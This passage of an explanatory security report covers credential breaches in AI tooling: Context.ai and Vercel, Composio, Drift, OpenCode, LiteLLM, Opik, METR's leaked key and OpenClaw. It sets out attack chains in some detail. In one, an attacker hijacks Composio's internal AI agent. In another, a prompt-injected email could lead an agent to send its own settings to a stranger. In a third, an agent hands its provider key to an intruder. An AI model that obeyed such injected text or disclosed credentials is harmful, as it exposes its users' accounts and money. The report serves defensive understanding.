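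### How the intruder got into Context.ai

Hudson Rock, a firm that collects and sells data stolen by infostealers, offered an explanation the day after the two companies' statements. Its report, *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026), traces the breach to a Context.ai employee whose computer was infected in February 2026 with Lumma, a common infostealer. The browser history showed that the employee had been looking for cheats for the game Roblox. The malware stole Google Workspace credentials and logins for several developer services, and Hudson Rock called it "highly probable" that the attackers got in this way.

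The timing fits, and logins of that kind would have been useful to an intruder. But part of the argument rests on Hudson Rock's database, which lists only one infected Context.ai employee. An intruder who used a different method would leave no record there. Hudson Rock also had a commercial reason to prefer this explanation. In its post, it argues that acting on the stolen data in time would have prevented the attack, and it ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration.

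Context.ai's statement does not mention malware. The Stack reported that the company had not publicly explained how the March intrusion began, and Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) describes the infostealer link as unconfirmed.

Trend Micro's first analysis dated the compromise to June 2024, a year before the Office Suite existed, and concluded that the intruder had gone unnoticed for 22 months. On 21 April the company changed the date to February 2026 and apologised for overstating the damage. Its corrected timeline marks the infostealer infection as "confirmed" and cites Context.ai's bulletin among its sources, but the bulletin does not mention the infection.

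| Claim | Origin | Confirmed by the companies? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder was in Context.ai's AWS environment in March 2026 | Context.ai | Yes |
| The intruder took consumer users' OAuth tokens | Context.ai | Yes, as "likely" |
| The intruder reached Vercel through an employee's Google account | Vercel and Context.ai | Yes |
| An infostealer infection in February 2026 opened the way | Hudson Rock | No |
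| The compromise began in June 2024 | Trend Micro | No, and Trend Micro withdrew it |
| The hacking group ShinyHunters was responsible | A seller using that name | No |

The seller asked $2 million for what he said was Vercel's data. Austin Larsen, a Google threat analyst, called him a likely imposter, according to CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*.

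Infostealers may also have given intruders keys to some Vercel customer accounts, which they could use without going through Context.ai. Vercel's wider search of its logs found a few customer accounts with signs of compromise that did not come from its own systems. CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems* quotes Rauch as saying that threat intelligence pointed to malware spread to find keys to Vercel and other providers.

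### Who was responsible

Context.ai said that Vercel was not its customer, that a Vercel employee had used a work account and accepted broad permissions, and that Vercel's Google Workspace settings appeared to have allowed this. Vercel traced the incident to the compromise of "a small, third-party AI tool".

These claims don't contradict each other. Context.ai has a fair point about the settings, because an organisation that uses Google Workspace can control which outside apps its staff connect, and Vercel's bulletin doesn't address the criticism. Valente (2026), of the research firm Forrester, made the related criticism that companies review the vendors they buy from, and Context.ai didn't count as a vendor because nobody at Vercel had bought anything from it.

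But "Allow All" can only grant what an app asks for. Context.ai, or the service that ran its connections, wrote the list of permissions that the employee saw, and neither company has published it. Administrator settings also could not protect people who joined the consumer Office Suite with a personal Google account, because those accounts have no administrator. These users' only safeguards were their own judgement at the consent screen and the vendor's care with the tokens.

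Vercel is more to blame for how it handled environment variables. Developers had to mark each secret as sensitive by hand, and Trend Micro argues that few people use a control they must switch on separately for every secret. On 21 April Trend Micro noted a new overview page for variables but no change to the default. In a release of its command-line tool later that month, Vercel made variables on live sites and their previews sensitive unless the developer opts out.

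Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* announced that developers now choose between "Config", which stays readable, and "Secret", which doesn't. The form pictured in the announcement has Secret selected. The documentation described the two types by late August 2026. The same update retired an older team setting that forced every variable to be sensitive, so a hurried developer on such a team can again save a key as Config. A new optional setting requires the live site's secrets to differ from those used in testing, so a key leaked from a test version would not work on the live site.

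The announcement says that variables already marked sensitive become Secrets automatically, but it mentions no such conversion for unmarked variables, the kind the intruder read. Their owners still have to replace them. Vercel warned that deleting a project or account is not enough, because the database or model company will still accept the old key.

### Where Context.ai's tokens were

Context.ai wrote that its connections to outside applications ran through "another 3rd-party service", which it did not name. That service, and not Context.ai, may therefore have stored the tokens.

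The available evidence suggests that the tokens were stored on Context.ai's own servers, but does not prove it. Context.ai said the tokens were stolen during the March intrusion into AWS, before the environment was closed. Arcade (2026), which sells a competing way to connect agents to accounts, states outright that the environment held the tokens. Vercel also described the Google connection as belonging to Context.ai, which suggests that Context.ai had registered with Google under its own name.

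That last clue is weaker than it looks. Composio, for example, lets its customers register with Google themselves and still holds the resulting tokens for them. Until its breach, a customer could retrieve a connected account's access token in readable form. Nothing links Composio to Context.ai, but if Context.ai used a service that worked the same way, an intruder in its AWS environment could have found the key to that service and used it to fetch the tokens. In either case, breaking into Context.ai was enough to reach the grants, because an outside service would have changed where the tokens were stored without reducing what Context.ai's servers could do with them.

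Using an outside service also adds a new risk, because that service holds grants for many vendors at once.

### Composio: one store behind many products

Composio disclosed its own breach on 21 May 2026. According to its bulletin, the intruder first took control of an internal AI agent that monitored the company's systems and reported failed connections. The intruder then reached the automated tools that repair those connections, and eventually ran their own code in the environment where Composio carries out actions for its customers' agents.

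Composio listed about 5,040 leaked connections, of which 5,001 were to GitHub accounts and 12 to Gmail accounts. Some of the rest were to the company's own test accounts. Composio put the total at 0.3 per cent of its active connections, which implies that it held between about 1.4 and 2 million. Much like Rauch at Vercel, Composio attributes much of the danger to a skilled attacker, probably helped by advanced AI. Neither company has published evidence for this, and a breached company has an interest in describing its attacker as exceptional.

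The intruder probably also had access to a temporary store containing 5,241 of the platform tokens that Composio issues to companies building on it. Each token belongs to a customer company, which may have many users. Composio could not tell which tokens the intruder had copied, and it deleted every one created before 23 May. Products still using a deleted token stopped working.

The cleanup shows how hard it is to empty a large store of grants in a hurry.

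- Composio revoked tokens for about 100 connected services, which meant that users had to reconnect accounts that the intruder may never have touched.
- Somewhat under 5 per cent of connections could not be revoked from Composio's side. Google, for example, refuses such requests for apps that an organisation's administrator has approved, and for apps whose registration no longer exists. A vendor closing a product should therefore revoke the grants first and delete the registration afterwards.
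- Most connections that used a plain API key instead of OAuth also had to be cancelled by the user at the other service. Composio wrote to more than 50 providers, including OpenAI and ElevenLabs, and asked them to cancel exposed keys themselves.
- Deleting a connection in Composio did not necessarily cancel the token behind it.

Hyperagent, an AI agent product, was one of the companies affected. It told its customers in *Composio Security Incident* (2026) that its own systems and code were untouched, but that Composio had reported the loss of some customers' GitHub tokens late on 21 May. Customers who had connected GitHub to Hyperagent were therefore relying on the security of Composio, a company they may never have heard of.

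### Salesloft Drift

The largest of these thefts came earlier and involved a business product, Drift, an AI chat agent that companies use to talk to their customers. Businesses typically connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. The Record reported that, according to Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated, an intruder had access from March to June 2025 to the GitHub account where Drift's owner, Salesloft, kept its code. The intruder then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for its customers' connections.

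Google's threat report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes how the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. He did not need a flaw in Salesforce because the tokens were valid. He copied records of customers, sales, users and support cases, then searched them for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a company that hosts business data. Larsen and colleagues concluded that his main aim was to harvest credentials.

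Support cases are a sensible place to look for credentials, because people paste passwords and keys into them when asking for help. The intruder in Vercel's systems similarly went through the environment variables. In both attacks, a grant gave access to data that contained secrets for other companies' systems. The number of grants in the first store is therefore only a lower limit on the damage, and finding the full extent requires searching everything that each grant could read.

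This also makes the victims hard to count. The threat report gives no total. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that they were affected, according to a later report in The Hacker News (2025). The real number probably lies between the two, because the larger figure includes organisations that the intruder only may have reached, and the smaller one leaves out any victims that did not come forward.

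Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft indicated then that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe, but on 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The intruder could reach only mailboxes connected to Drift. Google revoked those tokens too, and told every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially stolen.

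## Model keys pooled in consoles and gateways

Context.ai and Composio stored permissions to open their users' accounts. Developers also pool provider keys in similar stores, usually for good reasons.

Suppose the vendor behind Dana's assistant uses models from three companies: one for reading mail, a cheaper one for sorting it and a third as a backup. If all eight of its developers test against all three, their laptops alone hold 24 copies of provider keys. When a developer leaves, the vendor has to rotate three keys everywhere or trust that she has deleted her copies. A model gateway changes this arrangement.

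1. An administrator saves the three provider keys in the gateway.
2. The gateway issues a platform token, often with a budget attached, to each developer and each program.
3. A program sends its request with its platform token. The gateway checks the token and the budget, adds the right provider key and forwards the request to the model company.
4. The gateway records the cost and passes the reply back.

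Laptops no longer need provider keys, and the vendor can cut off one developer by revoking one token. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many teams run on their own servers. According to its documentation, it provides a single format for calling more than 100 models and automatically retries failed requests elsewhere. In *LiteLLM AI integration now available* (2025), the hosting company Heroku also recommends it for tracking spending. Hosted consoles do much the same job on the supplier's servers, so customers hand their keys to another company.

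### What pooling concentrates

A gateway is a form of credential broker, and it has to keep its provider keys in a form that it can recover.

Whether pooling makes a team safer depends on who shares the pool. Before the gateway, an infostealer on any one of the eight laptops would have found all three keys. If the team runs its own gateway, a thief has to break into one server, which the team can guard more closely than eight laptops. But a hosted console holds keys for many teams, and one break-in there can expose all of them, as happened at Composio.

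A gateway also handles the text of every request. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug that could expose keys without an intruder. If a team had added its own safety filter and the filter returned the whole request, LiteLLM could copy the request's login headers, including keys in plain text, into spending logs and monitoring records, where anyone with access could read them.

A team that runs a private gateway has to keep it patched and off the open internet. In October, Woollacott (2026) urged users to install a fix immediately in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. A month later, Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) reported Amazon's finding that AI agents were scanning for exposed gateways that hold keys.

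Most of these are developers' tools that Dana will probably never hear of, but her assistant depends on them. If a thief uses up the vendor's allowance at the model company, her assistant stops working. If malicious code runs on the gateway's server, it may be able to read her mail as the text passes through. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports LiteLLM in 36 per cent of the cloud environments in the company's data. That figure doesn't count pooled keys, because LiteLLM is also a code library that programs can use without running a gateway.

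### The OpenCode Console breach

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent made by the company Anomaly. Its hosted service, OpenCode Console, lets a team share access to models. According to *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026), Console stores each team's provider keys and uses them to make requests, so individual members never see the keys.

On the night of 16 October 2026 an intruder got into an older OpenCode system. OpenCode announced the breach the next day and emailed the users concerned. The email said the company had been decommissioning the system and warned that keys saved in users' workspaces, such as those for OpenAI and Anthropic, might have leaked. OpenCode also alerted Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

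A company is likely to pay less attention to a system it is about to switch off, but the keys in it still work. It is safer to delete the stored secrets before retiring the rest of the system. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), relaying TechCrunch's reporting, notes that OpenCode had not explained how the attackers got in or how it stored the keys. Dax Raad, a co-founder, said the breach did not affect the coding agent people run on their own computers, because keys entered there never reach the company.

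OpenCode said 1.4 per cent of Console users were affected. That percentage can't be applied to the roughly 13 million monthly users its chief executive claimed in July, because that figure was for OpenCode as a whole. The share was presumably higher among users with a key in Console, since the company said the victims were among those who had linked an outside provider.

The charges began before many users knew of the breach. *OpenCode 遭攻击* (杨, 2026) collects users' reports from online discussions. One user reported $400 of unauthorised charges at Anthropic. Another reported a Google bill of about €200 and said Google had suspended the project for excessive use. Some said that usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic reached them before OpenCode's email did. FintecDaily's *大批API账户被刷爆，OpenCode遭黑客围攻48小时，官方甩锅* (2026) describes a bill of more than $1,700 for a single day. These are individual complaints,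 and the people with the largest bills had the most reason to post, so they are weak evidence of the typical loss.

#### The link to distillation

OpenCode called the breach part of "a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, and it takes a very large number of them. Bot Mutiny notes that leaked keys can help people get these outputs in countries where access to American models is restricted.

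That makes the claim plausible, but the public evidence for it is thin. OpenCode did not say how the distillation happened. Some sceptics thought the label overstated an ordinary theft of keys, and FintecDaily accuses the company in its headline of shifting the blame. Large bills don't settle the matter, because any heavy use would produce them. The model companies can better test the claim, since they received the prompts. Someone collecting training data would probably send long, systematic series of questions, which should look different from thousands of strangers chatting or writing code.

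It made little difference to the owners, who had to cancel their keys and dispute the charges regardless of who had used them.

### LiteLLM: from a published file to a malicious release

Four days after OpenCode's announcement, an attacker published malicious code as an official LiteLLM release, and it reached users' machines. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), an analysis by two of the company's staff, traced the attack back five months.

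On 27 May someone at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool, separate from the gateway, that let AI agents propose changes to code. LiteLLM quickly noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

Overwriting a public file does not remove copies that other people have made, so only revoking the key would have helped. Poireault cites the security firm Safeguard, which advises OpenCode users to test every cancelled key and confirm that the service rejects it. This test takes a minute and would have shown LiteLLM that its master key still worked.

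It worked for another 136 days. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the agent platform, where he found the GitHub token that the agents used to submit their proposals. The agents needed only a narrow scope, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation and nobody had narrowed it, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. GitHub normally asks an owner to confirm sensitive actions with a second factor, but Jensen and Wang write that this kind of token is exempt because GitHub issues it after the second factor. Dana's access token is also issued after the second factor, so a thief who copies it avoids that check too.

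The attacker then ran jobs on LiteLLM's automated build system that sent him the secrets available there. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that he ran the jobs the same evening and deleted the records minutes later. The stolen secrets included two engineers' GitHub tokens and tokens for other internal systems, where he looked mainly for provider keys.

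On 21 October he used the tokens to publish version 1.107.0. The times below are in UTC. They come from The Hacker News and from Jensen and Wang, except for the last, which is based on Wiz's observations.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker lifts the restrictions on LiteLLM's release process and points it at a lookalike repository |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | The malicious version appears on PyPI, the public library of Python packages |
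| 11:46 | Infected container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the program, appear |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the infected images |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is testing stolen Amazon cloud logins |

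#### Why the approval rule did not stop it

Normally, an authorised engineer started a LiteLLM release, and a special account, usable only from a physical device in the office, approved it. That week, to publish fixes faster, LiteLLM let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker held two engineers' tokens, so he started the release with one and approved it with the other.

Jensen and Wang argue that the relaxed rule was not decisive, because the attacker could have used the owner's token to change it himself. They think he used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer conspicuous entries in the logs. This is reasonable, but he had already made conspicuous changes that morning, using the owner's token to override the restrictions on the release repository. He began doing so an hour and a half before the malicious version appeared, at about 4:40 a.m. Pacific time by the company's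 own account. An alarm on such changes might have stopped the release if someone had been awake to act on it.

The later analysis does not support LiteLLM's first statement that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". One token could override the repository's restrictions and also led to the two tokens that satisfied the approval rule. LiteLLM signs its releases so that users can check where they come from, but this did not help because its own release system signed the October version. Since 15 November the company has signed releases without a stored key. This leaves one less secret to steal, but it would not have made the October version look suspicious.

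#### What the release collected

Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, summarises the security firm SafeDep's analysis of the code. The malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. It collected cloud logins, browser passwords, environment variables and the provider keys in the gateway's database, and it installed a backdoor. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) likewise lists cloud credentials, developers' secrets and provider keys among the malware's targets.

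For a product like Dana's, the environment variables may matter more than the provider keys. A vendor that runs LiteLLM on the same server as the rest of its program might also keep its Google client secret in those variables, or the key that decrypts its users' refresh tokens. An attacker who stole them along with the model keys could then gain access to thousands of mailboxes.

The number of teams that lost secrets is unknown. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads in the roughly two hours that the package was available. One automated build system may download a fresh copy many times a day, so this count is not the number of victims. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release. But some of the theft clearly succeeded, since Wiz saw the attacker testing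 stolen Amazon cloud logins within about four and a half hours of the upload, to see which AI models each account could use.

#### The compromise in March

Attackers had already published malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) says that two versions were available for about 40 minutes, and traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build process that attackers had compromised first. LiteLLM's *Security Update* said that its official container image was safe because it installs fixed versions of its dependencies. Five months later, stolen credentials linked to the attack were still surfacing. *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the security company CybelAngel, describes a 153-gigabyte collection that matched more than 2,000 organisations. Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500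 Organizations* (2026) gives the higher figure in its title, but says only that the releases "may have" exposed the credentials. LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but the October attacker got in through a key unrelated to Trivy.

### Opik: a key that the owner could not read back

Opik is a platform for testing and monitoring AI applications, made by the company Comet, which is unrelated to Perplexity's Comet browser. Developers use it to have one model grade another's answers, for example to check that a support assistant follows a refund policy. Opik has to call the grading model, so it stores API keys for model providers.

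*Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026), an article by a consultant, describes a breach at Comet. Between 24 and 26 October, an intruder used a platform token from an inactive account to enter some of Comet's internal test workspaces. The account had no administrator rights and no access to customers' workspaces, but a flaw in Opik's settings for model providers gave the intruder 29 keys that Comet itself used for OpenAI and Anthropic.

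Opik's settings page hides saved keys, so nobody can read them there. But Opik still has to send the key to the model company with each request, and the same settings include the web address where it sends those requests. If someone changes the address and leaves the saved key in place, the server may send the key to a machine they chose. Comet hasn't published the exact method, but its fix suggests this one. Users must now re-enter the key whenever they change the address, and Opik restricts which addresses it will contact.

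Hiding a key on the screen therefore protects it only if the people who can edit the settings can't send it elsewhere. According to Comet's guidance, exploiting the flaw required permission to edit provider settings. It is unclear whether the inactive account had that permission or the intruder used other accounts he created.

An AI provider noticed unusual activity and alerted Comet to the intrusion. Comet concluded from its access logs that the intruder did not reach customers' data or customers' own keys. The incident did not affect teams that run Opik themselves, though earlier versions had the same flaw. Brinsa points out that the standard self-hosted installation has no login, so anyone who can reach it over the network can edit the settings.

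Braintrust, which sells a similar testing service, had a more direct break-in earlier in the year. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that hackers entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts and compromised provider keys that customers had stored. Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* quotes the company's advice to rotate any "org-level" provider keys. These keys cover a customer's whole organisation, far more than a grading tool needs.

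### What thieves do with a provider key

A provider key is convenient to steal because it gives the thief direct use of a paid service. He can send his own requests, and the model company bills the key's owner. He doesn't need to get into a mailbox or find a buyer for a list of names. Wiz calls the cloud version "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services through stolen cloud accounts at the victims' expense.

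A thief can also sell the access. With a few hundred keys, he could run his own gateway and charge customers less than the model companies do. The customers would need no account, and when one key stopped working, the gateway would switch to the next, as legitimate gateways do when a provider fails. Published reports of the October thefts don't establish whether anyone did this with the keys from OpenCode or LiteLLM.

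An attacker used one stolen key to get about $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal server behind a login page. The app, which an AI had largely written, had a fault that silently disabled the login. The attacker found the server, asked an agent for its provider key and got it.

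Two unusual things about METR helped him. Its staff were used to heavy traffic and odd errors because it runs large evaluations. The model developer had also given METR free access, so there was no bill to alarm anyone, and the developer in effect bore the cost. A small startup would probably notice sooner, because a bill of that size would use up its money.

Other attackers appear to want the same thing. In May, METR received a tip that financially motivated hackers, perhaps seeking access to frontier models, were targeting it. On 21 October, the day of the LiteLLM release, the hosting company Railway told all its customers to replace their environment variables, which it stores as Vercel does. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Railway believes the attack was one of a series against platform companies in search of provider keys. Attackers evidently value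 these keys enough to break into a company that only stores them, though the link between the attacks is Railway's own inference.

Consumers can lose paid access without holding a provider key. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026) describes thieves who copied signed-in sessions for Anthropic's Claude from infected computers and used up the owners' allowances. Owners can also face extra charges if the account buys more usage automatically. According to the OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026), Anthropic revoked access, removed payment methods and refunded victims. OODA Loop's *Hackers are stealing Claude tokens from subscribers* describes a subscriber named De Swardt who watched his usage climb while he did no work, then lost access himself when Anthropic suspended his paid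 account and cancelled his sessions. Anthropic refunded him £44.49 for the rest of the month on a $200 plan.

### Limits at the model company

The thief contacts the model company directly, so the vendor's server can't block him. The model company has to enforce any limits on the key.

#### Spending limits and alerts

A spending limit caps the loss from a stolen key. Suppose the vendor of Dana's assistant spends $300 on models on an ordinary day and $900 on its busiest, and sets a limit of $1,000 a day. A thief who takes the key at midnight can then cost the vendor at most $1,000 that day. But once he has used up the limit, the model company refuses the vendor's requests too, and Dana's assistant stops working. A lower limit would reduce the loss further, but an ordinary busy day could then shut down the product.

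An alert avoids the outage because it only sends a message, but spending continues until somebody reads it. Several OpenCode users lost money overnight. METR could not set a limit on its stolen key because the model developer offered none for keys of that kind. METR has since added spending alerts wherever it can and set up monitoring for unusual use.

#### Separate keys for separate jobs

Poireault reports that Safeguard advised OpenCode's users to create project-specific keys, restrict them to the services each project needs, and give Console its own key, separate from the live product's. If the vendor does this and Console leaks, it can revoke Console's key at once without Dana noticing. If Console and the live product share a key, revoking it stops both, so the vendor has a reason to hesitate while the thief keeps spending. Brinsa makes the same point about testing tools.

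Restricting a key's permissions protects data as well as money. A narrower ElevenLabs key would have kept Rabbit's past replies private, which a spending limit would not have done.

These measures limit each owner's loss more than they limit the thief's gain. If a console holds 1,000 keys, each limited to $1,000 a day, someone who copies them all can still use up to $1 million of model access in a day. No customer loses more than $1,000 that day, but the thief still has a reason to attack the console.

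#### Detection and suspension

Model companies can compare a key's current use with its normal use, which their customers can't do. A small product that has always sent requests from one server stands out when its requests start arriving from dozens of places. Several victims in these incidents got their first warning from a model company. One such company alerted Comet, OpenCode users reported receiving alerts before OpenCode's email, and OpenAI warned a Vercel customer before Vercel's announcement.

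Detection is not reliable, though. The METR theft ran for three weeks, and METR says it noticed the rise in usage itself and then alerted the model developer. METR's legitimate traffic was so heavy and irregular that a thief's requests may not have looked unusual to METR or the developer.

Suspending an account can also stop the owner's legitimate services. FintecDaily describes a developer whose entire Google Cloud account, which ran a live product, shut down when use of the stolen quota triggered Google's fraud controls. Google's systems presumably could not tell the thief's requests from the owner's by the key alone, since both used the same one. A developer who keeps a model key in a separate project from the database and live site has less to lose from a suspension.

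## Agents that run on the user's own computer

Someone who doesn't want a company like Context.ai to hold her refresh tokens can run the agent herself. She installs it on her laptop or a small rented server, enters her own provider key and connects her accounts directly. No vendor then stores everyone's tokens, but each user must guard her own, usually without a security team or anyone reading the logs.

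Storing tokens on users' own computers may not reduce the average number of thefts. Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant. If a hosted vendor has a 1 per cent chance each year of having all its users' tokens stolen, and each person running the assistant at home has a 1 per cent chance of losing her own tokens to malware, an average of 100 users a year lose their tokens in both cases. With hosted storage, no tokens are stolen in most years, but a breach exposes all 10,000 users at once. With local storage, about 100 people lose their tokens every year, mostly to different thieves, none of whom can pick the most valuable accounts from a full list.

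The comparison assumes that local thefts are independent. If every copy of a program has the same flaw, one attacker can search the internet for copies and run a script against each. The loss could then approach that of a vendor breach, and there would be no vendor to warn users or revoke their tokens in bulk, as Composio did.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, had flaws of this kind. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, it began as Clawdbot, became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and was renamed OpenClaw by the end of that week. In February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, and the project began moving to a foundation that OpenAI supports, SecurityWeek reported. OpenClaw connects to mail, calendars and chat apps, and can run commands on the user's computer. But the language model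 usually runs on a model company's servers, so the text of the user's mail leaves her computer unless she also runs a model locally.

### What OpenClaw keeps on disk

OpenClaw keeps most of its data in one folder in the user's home directory. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* tells users to assume anything in this folder may contain secrets or private data. The table combines that document's file list, as of September 2026, with files that Hudson Rock found in a stolen copy of the folder. The last column is based on the type of secret.

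| File | What it holds | What a copy gives a thief |
|---|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` | Settings, which may include the control panel's token, chat-bot tokens and provider keys | Entry to the panel if he can reach it, control of the bots, model use at the owner's expense |
| `credentials` folder | Logins for chat apps such as WhatsApp | The user's messages |
| `openclaw.sqlite` | Shared secrets, and access and refresh tokens for some connected tools | Those accounts, without a password |
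| `openclaw-agent.sqlite`, one per agent | Logins for model companies, and transcripts | Model use at the owner's expense, private text |
| `device.json` | A private key that identifies the user's device | Possibly, recognition as that device |
| `soul.md`, `MEMORY.md` and similar | The agent's standing instructions and its notes about the user | Her habits, plans and contacts |

A text editor can't display the two SQLite database files neatly, but that doesn't mean they are encrypted. OpenClaw states that its shared secret store is unencrypted and relies on file permissions, which should let only the user's own account open the files. Those permissions keep out other people with accounts on the same machine, but they don't stop a program that the user starts herself, because it runs with her permissions. Most malware arrives that way.

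The agent also runs with the user's permissions. In personal setups, OpenClaw lets the agent run commands by default without asking for approval each time. If the agent reads an email containing a prompt injection, it may open its own settings file and send the contents to a stranger. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* argues that encryption would not be enough, because every skill the user installs can read the same stored keys. Auth0 sells an alternative, but the argument is sound for any secret that the agent's own programs can decrypt.

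### A panel that trusted its own computer

Users manage OpenClaw through a control panel, a web page served by the program that runs the agent. OpenClaw calls this program the Gateway, but it serves one user's agent and is not a model gateway like LiteLLM. In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, who runs the security testing firm Dvuln, found control panels exposed on the open internet. He told Krebs on Security (2026) that a stranger who gets into one can read every credential the agent uses and months of private messages. The intruder can also change what the owner sees, for example by filtering out messages.

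The panel was meant for a browser on the same computer. Every computer can connect to itself at the address 127.0.0.1, or "localhost", and outsiders can't connect to a program that listens only there. OpenClaw therefore treated any connection from that address as the owner's and approved it automatically, which seems reasonable for a laptop.

But many people wanted to reach their agent from a phone, so they put it on a rented server behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside traffic and forwards it. The rule failed in this setup.

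1. A stranger's browser connects to the proxy over the internet.
2. The proxy, which runs on the same machine as OpenClaw, opens its own connection to the panel and forwards the stranger's request.
3. OpenClaw looks at where that connection comes from and finds its own computer.
4. It approves the stranger as the owner.

OpenClaw wrongly treated a visitor's network location as proof of identity. A proxy can report the visitor's real address in an extra line of the request, but anyone can write such a line, so the server has to know which proxies to trust. Bitdefender calls the cause a classic deployment misconfiguration, which puts much of the responsibility on users. This understates OpenClaw's responsibility, because proxies are a standard way to put a program on the web. Fogel and Cohen (2026) also report in *Caught in the Wild* that OpenClaw shipped with login disabled by default until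 late January.

Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy that imitated an OpenClaw server. The first probes arrived within minutes, and within hours attackers were sending requests written for OpenClaw's own protocol. OpenClaw has since reversed its rule for proxies that log users in on its behalf. It now rejects requests from proxies on the same machine unless the user explicitly allows them and lists the proxy's address.

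### A link that chose where the token went

Requiring a login did not fully protect the panel because of a second flaw, CVE-2026-25253 (CVE numbers come from a public catalogue of software flaws). The user logs in with a platform token, which her browser saves for later visits. The panel can connect to OpenClaw servers at different addresses, and it accepted the address from the link that opened its page. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that as soon as the page loaded, the panel connected to this address without checking it and sent the saved token.

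An attacker could therefore write a link that opened the victim's own panel but named the attacker's server as the one to contact. One click on it gave the attacker the victim's token, which he could use to switch off OpenClaw's restrictions on the agent and then run commands on her computer.

Setting OpenClaw to listen only on the user's own machine did not prevent this attack. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the victim's browser made the outgoing connection, and a firewall normally allows those. The browser is also behind the firewall with the panel, so a malicious page open in it can attempt connections that its author could not make from outside.

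Opik's settings page had much the same flaw, and Opik's fix, which tied the saved secret to one address, would have worked here too. OpenClaw now applies part of this idea elsewhere. It ignores any provider keys or service addresses in a settings file that comes with a downloaded project folder, so a stranger's project can't redirect the agent's traffic.

Researchers at the security company DepthFirst found the flaw, and version 2026.1.29 fixed it before the public announcement in early February. The catalogue entry reproduced by GCVE (2026) records a demonstration of the attack but no actual attacks, and the University of Toronto knew of no confirmed widespread use. The fix reached only users who updated, whereas a hosted vendor would have repaired its panel for everyone at once.

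### How many panels the scans found

Published counts of OpenClaw installations on the open internet range from about 1,800 to more than 250,000. They come from searches that used different methods on different dates.

According to HackingPassion, O'Reilly used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Censys, which continually scans the internet, searched for web pages with the panel's title. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* added up the installations that the security rating firm Bitsight saw over 13 days. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) searched Censys's data for the software's technical fingerprint and compared the result with an earlier count by SecurityScorecard, another rating firm. The largest number comes from a public "watchboard" described in AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed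 Online*.

| Date | Who counted | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January 2026 | O'Reilly | Over 1,800 | Control panels on Shodan |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Pages with the panel's title |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Over 30,000 | Installations seen during the period |
| February (peak) | SecurityScorecard | 135,000 | Servers matching a fingerprint |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Servers matching a fingerprint that answered a probe |
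| Undated | The watchboard | 250,586 | Entries on a public list |

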